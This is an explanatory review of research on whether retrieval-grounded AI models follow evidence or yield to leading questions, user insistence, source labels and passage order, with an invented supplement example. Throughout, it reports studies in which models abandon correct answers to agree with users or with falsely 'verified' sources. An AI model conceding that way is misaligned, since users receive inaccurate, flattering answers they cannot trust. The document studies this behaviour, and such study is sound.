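# Whether Retrieval-Grounded AI Assistants Follow the Evidence or the Prompt, the User and the Ranking

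## What the assistant is given and what it should do with it

A retrieval-grounded assistant is a language model that answers questions using passages that software retrieves from a document collection or the web. Engineers call this technique retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Chatbots that search the web work this way, as do many tools that companies use with their own files. The passages can be newer and more specialised than the model's built-in knowledge (what it would answer from its training alone), and readers can check them.

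Besides the passages, the model receives the user's wording, the earlier conversation and instructions from whoever runs the product. All of these can change the answer, as can the order of the passages. The answer should change when the evidence gets stronger, weaker or narrower, but not when someone merely rephrases the question, insists, or reorders the passages. Assistants do not always meet that standard, and researchers disagree about why.

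### From question to answer

Engineers cut the documents into chunks before any questions arrive. The chunks overlap slightly so that a cut does not separate a sentence from its context. When a user asks a question, the software turns it into one or more search queries. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the usual methods: rewriting the question for clarity, splitting a compound question into parts, adding related terms, or having a model write a hypothetical answer and then searching for text that resembles it.

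Query rewriting matters more in a conversation, because a follow-up such as "What about his patents?" is useless as a search query. As *RAGSmith* (2025) explains, the software has to recover a self-contained question from the earlier turns. The conversation therefore affects which evidence is retrieved, and the model's own guesses can affect it too. In the system that *UiS-IAI@LiveRAG* (2025) describes, the model first writes a short answer without any documents, then writes further queries about different aspects of that answer. This is a sensible way to try to avoid the omissions that a narrow query causes, but a wrong first guess could also steer the search.

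The software then ranks the documents, usually in the two stages that *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes. First, one encoder turns the query into a vector, a list of numbers, and another does the same for each document. The software multiplies the query's vector by each document's vector coordinate by coordinate, adds up the products, and keeps the documents with the highest totals. A second model, the reranker, then processes the query together with each remaining document to compute a finer score, which takes more computation.

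Both scores measure how relevant a passage is to the question, not whether it is true. A shop's web page that repeats the user's question in its heading may score very well. Some systems correct for this slightly at the next step, when the software assembles the passages, removes duplicates and perhaps prefers recent or specialist sources. But the passages still reach the model ranked essentially by relevance.

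The software then adds the passages to the model's context, which is all the text the model processes before it replies. The context also includes the system's instructions and the conversation. The model generates its answer from all of this text, often with a citation for each claim.

Developers train models to treat the parts of the context differently. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, labels every message by its origin: the system, the developer of the application, the user, the assistant itself, or a tool such as a search engine. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the resulting order of precedence the chain of command. Instructions in a tool's output have no authority by default, but according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 revision lets models treat some tool outputs as having implicit authority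 when this fits what the user wants. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) has a similar rule for Claude models. It classes search results and documents as "conversational inputs". The model should judge how reliable they are, with some scepticism toward low-quality websites, and treat any instructions inside them as information.

A chain of command determines whose instructions the assistant should follow, but not who is right about medicine. The assistant should put a user's instructions ahead of any in a search result, yet a clinical trial in the search results is far better evidence about a drug than the user's say-so.

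### An invented example

The supplement, studies and figures in this example are invented. Someone asks an assistant, "Does silverroot lower blood pressure?" The assistant's search returns three passages.

- A report of a randomised trial in adults over 60. After 12 weeks, systolic pressure (the upper number) had fallen by 5 points more in the silverroot group than in the placebo group. A review panel has graded this as moderate-certainty evidence.
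- A report of an uncontrolled study. Forty adults of all ages took silverroot for eight weeks and their pressure fell by 9 points on average. There was no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of the fall the supplement caused.
- A seller's page, with the line "clinically proven to lower blood pressure at any age".

A good answer would be that silverroot probably lowers blood pressure somewhat in adults over 60 who take it for 12 weeks, but that the trial does not show what it does for younger people or over a longer time. The assistant might add that the uncontrolled study included younger adults but cannot establish whether silverroot works for them.

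The assistant's answer may change even when the evidence stays the same. If a user asks "Why does silverroot work so well for blood pressure?", the assistant may explain how the supplement works without mentioning how little evidence there is that it does. If the user says "No, it works for everyone", the assistant may apologise and drop the age limit. If the seller's page moves from third to first in the ranking, the answer may open with "clinically proven".

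The leading question may also change the search query and so bring in different pages, perhaps more of the seller's. The assistant would then be answering from different evidence, so a different answer would not necessarily mean that it read the evidence badly. To measure the effect of the wording alone, experimenters have to hold the passages fixed.

### What makes evidence good

People who complain that an assistant ignores evidence quality may mean that it trusted a disreputable source, relied on a weak study, or claimed more than a sound finding supports. The silverroot passages illustrate all three problems, and each needs a different fix.

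The first consideration is the source's standing, meaning who published the claim and what checking it went through. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorted about 40,000 medical documents into tiers. Official evidence-based guidelines and regulators' safety notices were at the top, professional consensus statements in the middle, and textbooks and validated hospital procedures at the bottom. Unvetted web pages were excluded. The benchmark recorded the certainty of the evidence and the strength of the recommendation in separate fields, without inferring either from the tier. That was wise, because a national guideline can report a weak finding and an obscure journal can publish an excellent trial.

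The strength of the study depends on its method. Medical reviewers commonly rate it with the GRADE scheme, which sorts evidence into high, moderate, low and very low certainty. *Accuracy of epilepsy screening tools in community and primary care settings*, a plan for a systematic review, lists the reasons for marking evidence down. Reviewers look for bias in how researchers ran the studies, imprecision (often from small samples), disagreement between studies, and a tendency of journals to publish only positive results. They also look for "indirectness", where the participants, treatment or outcomes differ from those in the question.

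Indirectness differs from the other items on that list because it depends on who is asking. The silverroot trial is good evidence for a woman of 70 and rather poor evidence for a man of 40, even though how well it was run is the same for both. GRADE combines indirectness with the other items into a single grade. For judging assistants, it helps to assess it separately as a question of claim limits, meaning the population, period, setting or degree of certainty to which a finding is restricted.

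Zhao and colleagues checked whether a cited guideline applied to the patient, including its age range, threshold, unit of measurement and region, rather than treating the citation as proof. Ten models scored between 0.975 and 0.997 (out of 1) on recalling what guidelines recommend. On real laboratory reports, where they had to notice the problem and use the right evidence, they scored between 0.182 and 0.447. Part of that drop comes from the marking, since many points depended on naming a source, usually a Chinese guideline, that the prompt had not asked for. The more telling number is the average of 0.366 for the stage that tested whether models judged a rule applicable and applied it properly, but it also calls for some caution because the physicians who checked the automatic marking agreed with one another least at that stage.

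An evidence tier is a grade of how strongly a source or a body of evidence supports a claim. Sometimes the grade is given in a label, like the panel's "moderate" on the silverroot trial. More often the assistant has to work it out, for instance by noticing that a page's author has something to sell.

The wording of the answer should show the tier. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, an overview of medical reviews, gives the phrasing for each GRADE level. With high certainty a treatment "reduces" a risk, with moderate certainty it "probably" does, and with low certainty it "may". At the lowest level the effects are "very uncertain". An assistant that deletes "probably" from the good silverroot answer to make the sentence crisper has therefore changed the claim.

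### Two requirements

We can write the assistant's answer as *A*(*E*, *x*), where *E* is the evidence, with its tiers and limits, and *x* is everything that has no bearing on what is true. That includes prompt style (the wording, tone or format of the request), rank order, and conversational pressure, meaning disagreement, insistence or a claim of authority without a checkable reason.

Invariance requires that *A*(*E*, *x*) = *A*(*E*, *x*′), so the answer stays the same when the style, order or pressure changes. Responsiveness requires that *A*(*E*, *x*) and *A*(*E*′, *x*) differ in the right direction whenever *E* and *E*′ justify different conclusions. Two answers are the same if they make the same claims with the same limits and the same confidence. A user who asks for plain English or a single sentence should get it, as long as the answer keeps limits such as "adults over 60".

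Neither requirement is worth much alone. A program that answers every question about silverroot with "It probably lowers blood pressure in adults over 60" is perfectly invariant, because leading questions and pressure from the user never change its answer. But it would give the same answer after the investigators had withdrawn the trial, or after a better one had found no effect. A program that changes its answer whenever anything in its input changes would also respond to new evidence, so someone who tested it only with new evidence might think it open-minded. To detect both faults, a tester has to vary the evidence and the irrelevant matter separately, which is the idea behind the formal measures of these failures.

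OpenAI says that on objective questions the facts in a reply "should not differ based on how the user's question is phrased", and that where views conflict the assistant should give each one attention in proportion to its acceptance and its evidential support. The text does not specify which should take priority when the two diverge. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith favor evidence more clearly. They want the model's confidence to follow evidence and sound reasoning even where that is in tension with official scientific bodies.

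All this describes what the companies want. OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully match its document, which it keeps revising. An August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which is the problem with the leading question about silverroot.

### When the user's message is evidence

Invariance isn't simple to enforce, because users know things and an assistant can't disregard everything they say about the facts. OpenAI illustrates the difference between evidence and assertion with two imaginary conversations in which the assistant maintains that the Earth isn't flat. In one, the user points out that the horizon looks flat, and the sample reply explains that the Earth is too large for the curve to show from the ground. In the other, the user repeats that the Earth is flat without offering any evidence, and the reply politely stands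 by the scientific consensus.

Suppose the silverroot user writes, "I'm 45." The trial is as strong as before, but the user now falls outside its limits, so the advice should change. If the user pastes in a genuine notice that the journal has retracted the trial, the assistant should also change its answer about the over-60s. Anthropic counts documents that users share as conversational inputs, so the assistant should scrutinize the notice as it would a search result. "I'm a cardiologist and you're wrong" contains no reason that anyone could check. An assistant that changes its answer in response is being sycophantic, because it gives the user's view more weight than the support offered for it deserves.

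Many messages fall in between. "My pressure dropped ten points when I took it" is very weak evidence, a single uncontrolled case, and should barely change the answer. "I read that a newer trial found nothing" is a lead, and an assistant that can search should probably look for the trial.

### Grounded, correct and proportionate

Many developers check whether the passages support an assistant's answer. If they do, the answer is grounded. An answer is correct if it is true, and proportionate if it claims no more and no less than the evidence as a whole warrants, including the passages it does not cite.

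An assistant that replies "Silverroot is clinically proven at any age" and cites the seller's page has given a perfectly grounded answer, because the page contains those words. But the answer claims far more than the evidence supports. If later trials show that silverroot works at every age, the answer will have been correct by luck. If a larger trial instead overturns the first, the careful answer about adults over 60 could prove false, but it would still have been the right thing to write on the evidence available.

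Measurements confirm that correct answers are not always faithful to the supplied passages, and that faithful answers are not always correct. *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026) reports results for a language model before and after its developers adapted it to modern Greek. Before, 29.4% of its answers were correct but only 25.2% were faithful, so some correct answers had no support in the passages. Afterwards, 66.9% were correct and 84.5% were faithful, so some faithful answers were wrong.

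*DataTrace* (2026) found correct answers without support in a different task, in which AI agents look for the root cause of faults in data. Between 14.8% and 23.1% of the correct answers from each of seven recent models were ungrounded. These rates are imprecise because the samples were small, and every model's confidence interval reaches down to zero. Still, the strongest model's rate (14.8%) was close to the weakest's (16.0%), which gives little reason to expect the problem to disappear as models improve.

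Systems with the same accuracy can differ in how well their sources support their claims. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, had two legal experts mark answers to 300 questions about residential tenancies in New South Wales. Two versions of the system both got 83.7% of the answers right. The cited material fully supported 84.5% of the important claims in one version and 91.2% in the other, which also checked its statements against the cited sources. Both used Llama 3.1 8B, a small, old model, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. The experts' criteria will stay useful for longer. They asked whether a reader could trace the cited material, whether it applied to the case, and whether it supported the claim. A citation could meet one of these criteria and fail another.

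Overstatement needs a separate check, because a model can find the right passage, cite it accurately and still claim more than it supports. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning from supplied text, calls this an "overreaching claim". In the part of the benchmark that tests inference, such claims made up 34.4% of the errors, the same share as misreadings of an argument. For example, the silverroot trial did find a fall in blood pressure, but an assistant that writes "silverroot lowers blood pressure" and links to the trial leaves out who was studied and for how long.

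## Competing explanations of why answers depart from the evidence

Researchers offer five main explanations for errors such as dropping silverroot's age limit because a user insisted. Training may have rewarded agreeing with users. The assistant may have given too much weight to the user's remark as evidence. It may have relied on the seller's page because the wording matched the question. Its search may have missed the better evidence. Finally, the test may be misleading, either because the error is rare in ordinary use or because the assistant was following its instructions.

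More than one of these explanations can apply to the same assistant, but they require different fixes. For example, better training data won't correct an answer that departs from the evidence because the assistant never opened the trial report.

### Training rewards agreement

Most developers refine their assistants with human feedback. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second model, called a preference model or reward model, learns from these choices to score answers, and developers then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly. If people tend to choose answers that agree with them, the assistant will learn to agree.

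The classic evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023), in which Anthropic researchers analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from the company's preference data. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs, and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people had chosen. It predicted 71.3% of unseen choices correctly, about as many as a far larger preference model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

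The team then tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored an answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. This figure overstates the support for the theory, because the correction came without any explanation, while the agreeing answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also chose the correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters were not the people who held the misconceptions, so a wish to be agreed with does not fully explain their choices, and some probably found the wrong answer convincing.

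Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a small bias in the scores can grow. Training rewards high scores but penalises drifting far from the original model. In the ideal case, if the original model gives reply *y* with probability *P*(*y*) and the reply scores *r*(*y*), the new probability is

*P*′(*y*) ∝ *P*(*y*) · exp(*βr*(*y*)),

where *β* is how hard the training pushes. Suppose the original model agrees with a mistaken user in 20% of its replies, and agreeing replies score enough to make the exponential factor four times as large for them as for corrections. Agreement then has a weight of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and correction has a weight of 0.8, so the trained model agrees half the time. If the original model had never agreed, the training would have had nothing to multiply.

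To see how often real scores favor agreement, they used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question in which the user makes or hints at a mistake. Agreeing answers had the higher average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the top-scoring answer from a larger batch increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others. Selecting for higher scores therefore makes a model more truthful on most of the questions, although a fully trained model was still more sycophantic overall than the version before preference training.

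In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) later tested the idea that people reward agreement as such. They point out that an assistant should agree with a user who is right. They graded answers in three collections of human choices, then compared how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative with how often it was less agreeable. The share of comparisons in which it was more agreeable was higher by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, which Sharma and colleagues had also sampled, by 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between models, and by only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which gathers choices from five countries.

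Much of this preference was harmless. In the first two collections, the difference exceeded 14 points when the user had made a valid factual claim. When the user had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. People sometimes reward agreement with a mistaken user, but how often depends on who is choosing and what they think their task is. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these choices, but they note that a model rewarded for agreeing with users who are right might still learn to agree with users in general.

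Automated grading, in which one model scores another's answers against a written rubric, can also train a model to agree with users. In one experiment, a model-written rubric for "supportiveness" rewarded answers that "validate their views". After 1,000 training steps, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when trained with rubrics that emphasised such values, and 36.9% of the time with rubrics that suppressed them. The researchers had picked 20 values likely to show an effect, and 20 random values gave mixed results, so the experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how often.

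If assistants agree with users to please them, they should agree less when the user will never see the answer. They should also defer more to a claim when the user makes it than when a stranger does.

### The user's word counts as evidence, and for too much

Retrieval only helps if the assistant revises its answers in light of what it is given. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that sycophancy is better understood as this useful process gone wrong than as an attempt to win the user's approval.

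Bayes's rule sets a standard for how much weight new information should get. It multiplies the odds on a claim by how many times as likely the information is if the claim is true as if it is false. Suppose an assistant has good reason to put the odds at 4 to 1 that silverroot does nothing for younger adults, and users say "it works for everyone" twice as often when the remark is true as when it is false. The odds should fall to 2 to 1, and the assistant should keep its answer with less confidence. If it treats the remark as ten times as likely when true, the odds become 4 to 10 and it concedes.

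*BASIL* (2025) compares models with this standard. Sycophancy added to a model's error when the model had changed its estimate too much in response to the evidence, but usually brought it closer to the right probability by accident when it had changed its estimate too little. A model can therefore improve its answer by conceding to the user without having judged the evidence well.

The best evidence on where the habit of deferring to users comes from is *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, a study of 13 versions of open models saved at different stages of training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) added a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B" to multiple-choice questions. They measured the model's lead, which is the log probability of its own answer minus the log probability of the suggested answer, and the push, which is how much the suggestion reduced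 that lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead, so a model that rarely switches may simply have started with large leads.

Base models, which have only been trained to predict text, already deferred to such suggestions. They also ranked different speakers and wordings much as the finished models built from them did, agreeing in 196 of 200 comparisons. Because the base models had not yet been rewarded for pleasing people, these results are a serious problem for the view that such rewards cause the deference.

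When the user instead objected to an answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models largely kept their answers, while every later version gave up correct answers more often than its base. Later training clearly matters here, but the rewards used in it may not be the cause. In the Tülu 3 family, models conceded most often after the stage in which they imitate example conversations, and preference training then made concessions less frequent. Earlier researchers had disagreed about the origin of sycophancy partly because some measured how often models deferred to a claim in the question and others measured how often they gave in after an objection. The main experiments used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that answered with a single letter, so larger models that reason at length may behave differently.

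If this account is right, the assistant should follow the user's mistaken claim just as often when only an independent grader will read the answer. It should also follow false claims from a textbook or a search tool, and more often when the source looks more reliable.

### Surface cues stand in for quality

The model that reads the passages may weigh them by how well they match the question, much as the retrieval software does. This is a sensible shortcut, since a passage that repeats the question's words often contains the answer, but it favours pages like the silverroot seller's. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, found that models relied heavily on a page's relevance and largely ignored scientific references and neutral tone.

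A source's position and the repetition of a claim could mislead an assistant in the same way. Three sites that copy one press release provide one piece of evidence, but an assistant that judges a claim by how often it appears will count them as three.

Yao and colleagues found that models shifted toward B when given the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which doesn't say whether B is correct. The shift was at least half as large as the one caused by a professor's statement that B was correct. Naming a letter probably has an unusually strong effect when the answer must be a letter, so mentioning an answer may account for a smaller share of the effect with ordinary passages. Still, experimenters who skip this control will attribute to the user's opinion an effect that comes partly from mentioning the option.

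Unlike an assistant that overweights the user, one that reads this way would respond to the order of the passages but hardly at all to a "randomised trial" label.

### The search goes wrong first

The explanations so far all assume that the assistant has retrieved the relevant evidence. But even an assistant that evaluates documents perfectly will give wrong answers if the documents it retrieves are one-sided.

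*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes a person who updates beliefs by Bayes's rule. The person tells a chatbot a hypothesis and receives examples chosen to fit it. Each example raises the person's confidence, even though it was certain to fit. In the paper's experiment, 557 people tried to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, which was that all three had to be even. Of those who then saw random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those whose further examples came from an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot. In the comparison closest to the theory, 8.4% succeeded with examples chosen to fit their guesses and 14.1% with examples chosen to contradict them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

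In that experiment, the chatbot distorted the evidence and a person drew the conclusion. An assistant that searches can also end up drawing conclusions from distorted evidence, because a leading question can skew its search. Batista and Griffiths cite earlier research showing the same effect in people's searches, in which people searched for "caffeine health risks" rather than "caffeine health effects" and got results to match.

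In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) distinguish three ways an assistant can fail. It may never retrieve the opposing evidence, retrieve it but not open it, or open it and still answer wrongly. Only in the third case has the assistant misjudged evidence it read in full. Experiments with fixed passages cannot detect the first two. If searching is the main problem, most errors should disappear when the assistant receives the full text of all the evidence at once.

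### Much of the effect is small, or is obedience

Sceptics doubt that the laboratory results apply well to working products. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) reports that the order of passages matters much less with real search results than in controlled tests. Many tests of sycophancy are also designed to provoke it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a short user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models. They call this a stress test with synthetic users, not an estimate of how often the problem occurs in practice.

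Measured sycophancy also depends on what the tests count. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identify five ways researchers measure sycophancy and criticize the research for not evaluating how people perceive the answers. A reply that a grader marks as sycophantic might strike the user as ordinary politeness.

Other apparent failures occur because the model is following instructions. Wan and colleagues told their models to use only the supplied text, so a model that repeated a dubious page was partly doing as it was told. Companies may also give an assistant a source policy, an instruction about which source to prefer when sources conflict. If the policy puts the company's manual first and the assistant follows the manual over a better study, the assistant has not misjudged the study, and any fault lies with whoever wrote the policy.

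It is fair to warn that averages can exaggerate small effects, but they can also hide large ones. The user profile raised inappropriate agreement by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini. If the sceptics are right, the effects should shrink when tests use real search results, allow full answers and state clearly which source the assistant should prefer.

### Where a user's opinion takes over inside a model

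In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven small models multiple-choice questions preceded by a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average, with individual rates ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. These rates include questions the models would have got wrong anyway, so they overstate how often an opinion displaced a correct answer.

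A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the team calculated which answer the model would give if it stopped at each one. They scaled the results so that the least favoured option scored 0 and the most favoured scored 1. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the scores with and without the user's opinion were similar at first and diverged between layers 16 and 19. In runs with the opinion, the user's answer led from about layer 19, and the correct answer had never had a strong lead before then. The opinion therefore seems to have acted more by keeping the learned answer from forming than by overturning it.

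The team also swapped internal states between runs. Inserting the state from a run without the opinion cut Llama's agreement by 36%, and the reverse swap raised agreement to 47%. This shows that the state controls the answer, but that is expected at layer 32, the last layer, where the team made the swap. The result is therefore little help in locating where the error begins.

The behavioural results help more in choosing between the explanations. Claims of expertise changed the rate of agreement by no more than 4.4% in any model. This fits the surface-cue account and is evidence against the idea that models weigh a claim by its apparent support, at least in models this small. First-person opinions ("I believe") produced 13.6% more agreement on average than third-person ones ("they believe"). Rewards for agreeing with the user may be part of the cause, but they cannot be all of it, because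 all seven models showed this pattern, including OPT and Pythia, which are base models without preference training.

The experiment involved no searching, so it does not test whether searches go wrong. It also required single-letter answers, so it does not resolve the sceptics' objection. Nor does it establish layer 19 as the location of sycophancy. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied three proposed kinds of sycophancy that produce very similar text, and found that they had distinct internal representations from layer 14 onward and relied on different attention circuits.

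### Predictions that can be tested

Each column of the table changes one thing about the assistant's situation while the facts stay the same.

| Explanation | The user cannot see the answer | Source labels change | Passages are reordered | All the evidence is supplied at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training rewards agreement | Agreement falls | Little change, unless the label makes the claim the user's own | No change | Agreement with the user remains |
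| The user's word gets too much weight | Agreement stays the same | The answer follows the source that looks more reliable | Little change | The user's claim still gets too much weight |
| Surface cues stand in for quality | No change | Little change | The answer changes | Errors remain and follow wording, repetition and place |
| The search goes wrong first | No change | Changes matter mainly through which results the assistant opens | Order matters in search results, but not among passages supplied in full | Most errors disappear |
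| The effect is small, or is obedience | Little change | The answer changes if the source policy mentions the label | Little change with real search results | Little change, since there was little error to remove |

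## Is the user obeyed, or treated as one more source?

Suppose the silverroot user insists that the supplement works for everyone, and the assistant drops the age limit. Training may have taught it to please people, or it may have treated the remark as information and given it too much weight. Both would produce the same answer, so researchers can't tell them apart just by watching assistants concede. They have to change who makes the claim, or who will read the reply, while keeping the claim the same.

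### One false claim, several speakers

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira and colleagues ran such tests on four frontier models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna. They used multiple-choice questions that the model had answered correctly from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard academic questions. To each question they added a sentence supporting the wrong option that another model had found most plausible. They varied only the source of the claim, which could be the user ("I believe the answer is…"), a friend of the user, a professor, a textbook, or several independent sources in agreement. In one version, the model called a lookup tool that returned the wrong option.

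The models followed the credible outside sources far more often than the user, so they were not simply obeying the user. When the user backed one wrong option and a professor backed another, the models that changed their answer sided with the professor more often than with the user, in many cases by a large margin. The researchers swapped the two options between the speakers, so the difference was not due to one option being more tempting.

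The models also followed a source described as correct 90% of the time more often than one described as correct 50% or 20% of the time. They were right to favor it, and a short calculation shows how large the differences should be. Suppose a question has ten options and a source's mistakes fall evenly on the nine wrong ones. A 90% source then names a given option with probability 0.9 if that option is correct and 0.1/9, or about 0.011, if it is not. Its answer should multiply the odds on that option by 81, compared with 9 for the 50% source and 2.25 for the 20% source. A model that had put the odds at 50 to 1 against the option should switch to it for the 90% source and keep its original answer for the other two.

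The true factors are probably smaller, because the researchers chose the most tempting wrong option, which is where a source's mistakes would tend to fall. They also did not compare the changes with how sure each model should have been. The results therefore show that models rank sources sensibly, but not that they give each source the right weight. A model that repeats a rare mistake from a good textbook may still have judged the evidence well.

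The models look worse in the test of channels. A wrong answer from the lookup tool was among the most persuasive claims, but it swayed most models nearly as much when the user only said that the tool had returned it. That report is only as reliable as the user, so a model that treats it almost like the tool's own output is responding to a description of evidence it has not seen.

### What the private grader rules out

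A model might agree with users to win their approval, since they read its answers. To test this, the researchers told the models in one condition that the user would see the answer and might respond, and in the other that only an independent grader would ever see it. Both prompts said that only factual correctness would affect the score. The user's false claim shifted the models toward the wrong option by about the same amount in both conditions.

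Models that ignored the instructions would have produced the same result, so the researchers asked the tested models who would receive the answer. They also added a side task in which one choice earned points only if the user saw the reply and the other earned a fixed number regardless. The models correctly identified the audience and used that information when points depended on it.

This is good evidence against a model seeking approval by working out who is reading and adjusting its answer to suit them. It is much weaker evidence against approval-seeking learned in training. Somebody always reads the answers that are compared to produce preference data, so a model rewarded for agreement has no occasion to learn that agreement goes unrewarded when the user can't see it. The easiest thing to learn is a habit of leaning toward whatever follows "I believe", and that habit would persist with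 a private grader.

Therefore, only the calculating version of the theory predicts that agreement falls when the user cannot see the answer. The null result barely affects the argument from preference data. The deference that Yao and colleagues found in base models is still a bigger problem for that argument.

Two other results from Shapira and colleagues suggest that the models do tend to favour users. The models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from the user's friend. This could be defended on the grounds that the user has presumably read the question, but an unsupported claim is about equally poor evidence from either person.

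The other result comes from tests of two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Some users expressed only a wish, such as "I'd be pleased if you said" followed by a wrong option, which is no evidence that the option is right. Llama still abandoned correct answers 57.7% of the time after a wish, against 57.4% when users stated beliefs or doubts, and Qwen did so 73.6% of the time, against 51.3%. This is hard to describe as updating on evidence, though mentioning an option may account for part of the effect. The researchers do not report the same test on the frontier models.

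A more decisive experiment would train two copies of one base model, reward only one for agreement, and compare how much more each defers to a user than to a stranger.

### Resisting users and resisting textbooks

If deference to users is part of a general tendency to revise answers, models that seldom adopt users' suggestions should also seldom adopt those from better sources. Shapira and colleagues tested this by giving models a wrong suggestion on questions they had answered correctly and the correct answer on questions they had got wrong, in equal numbers. Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% of the time when it came from a credible source. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%.

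Opus looks like the better model on the figures for users alone, but many of the suggestions it rejected were correct, and it treated a textbook much like a user's hunch. Sonnet distinguished between the two more, by 20 points to Opus's 6, but accepted nearly everything a credible source suggested. Neither pattern would be desirable in an assistant reading the silverroot trial.

The researchers point out that comparing models in this way has a weakness, because a model that is surer of its answers will resist suggestions from anyone. They therefore also compared each model with itself, before and after simple measures against sycophancy. The system prompts they used mentioned only the user, but the models also became less willing to accept suggestions from reliable sources. This drop correlated with the drop in accepting the user's suggestions, at 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in the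 open ones.

The final experiment looked for a shared cause inside the two small models. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and the researchers wanted to find the ones that supported deference to users. They collected 512 examples of each model giving in. Let *ℓ* be the loss on such a reply, which rises as the reply becomes less likely. Setting a weight *w* to zero changes the loss by approximately

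Δ*ℓ* ≈ −*w* · ∂*ℓ*/∂*w*.

Removing a weight with a high average over the examples should make the model less likely to give in. The researchers first protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers, then set the 1,000 highest-ranked of the rest to zero, about one weight in ten million.

On prompts with the kinds of wording used to choose the weights, Llama's rate of giving in fell from 57.4% to 37.5% and Qwen's from 51.3% to 29.4%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect. Scores on most general tests changed little. The models could also still learn the meaning of made-up labels from examples in the prompt, so removing the chosen weights had not simply damaged their ability to use context.

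But the models also became less responsive to reliable sources, although none of the examples used to choose the weights contained one. The effect is clearest in the log-odds of an answer, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability the model gives it. In Llama, a reliable source's correct claim raised the log-odds of the right answer by 6.14 before the operation and by 2.86 after it, a drop of 53%, while the effect of a user's false claim fell by only 35%. The result was better in Qwen, where the reliable source's effect fell by 25% and the user's by 42%. Both kinds of influence fell in both models, but the size of one reduction relative to the other evidently varies.

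The researchers also repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. About 30% of the weights chosen for Qwen and 39% of those for Llama were the same as before. By comparison, selecting for sycophancy again with fresh examples gave 70% and 85% of the same weights, and selecting for factual recall gave 1% or less. The overlap is far too large to be chance, but most of the weights selected for one behaviour were not selected for the other.

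### Evidence that they can be separated

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and added a note attributing a wrong answer either to "the verified source" or to a user claiming to be a domain expert. When the note cited the verified source, seven of the models gave up 45–88% of their correct answers, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gave up only 0.6%.

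In GPT-5.4, the source's note raised the rate of wrong answers by 34.5 percentage points, while the user's claim lowered it by 3.1 points. In Grok 4.20, the note raised it by 79.6 points and the user's claim by 0.8. Both models were barely swayed by a self-declared expert but accepted false answers from something labelled "verified". A developer who tested them only for sycophancy would have missed the larger problem. Resistance to users doesn't guarantee resistance to sources, although Claude Opus 5 showed both.

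Kumar and Chopra then tried to switch off the two kinds of deference separately. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a vector. The researchers averaged these vectors over prompts with a source's claim, subtracted the average over prompts without one, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a "source direction", *v*. They then removed that direction from the model's internal state *h* by computing

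*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*.

They built a "user direction" the same way. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often each model accepted the wrong answer.

| Model | Direction removed | Wrong claim from the source | Wrong claim from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
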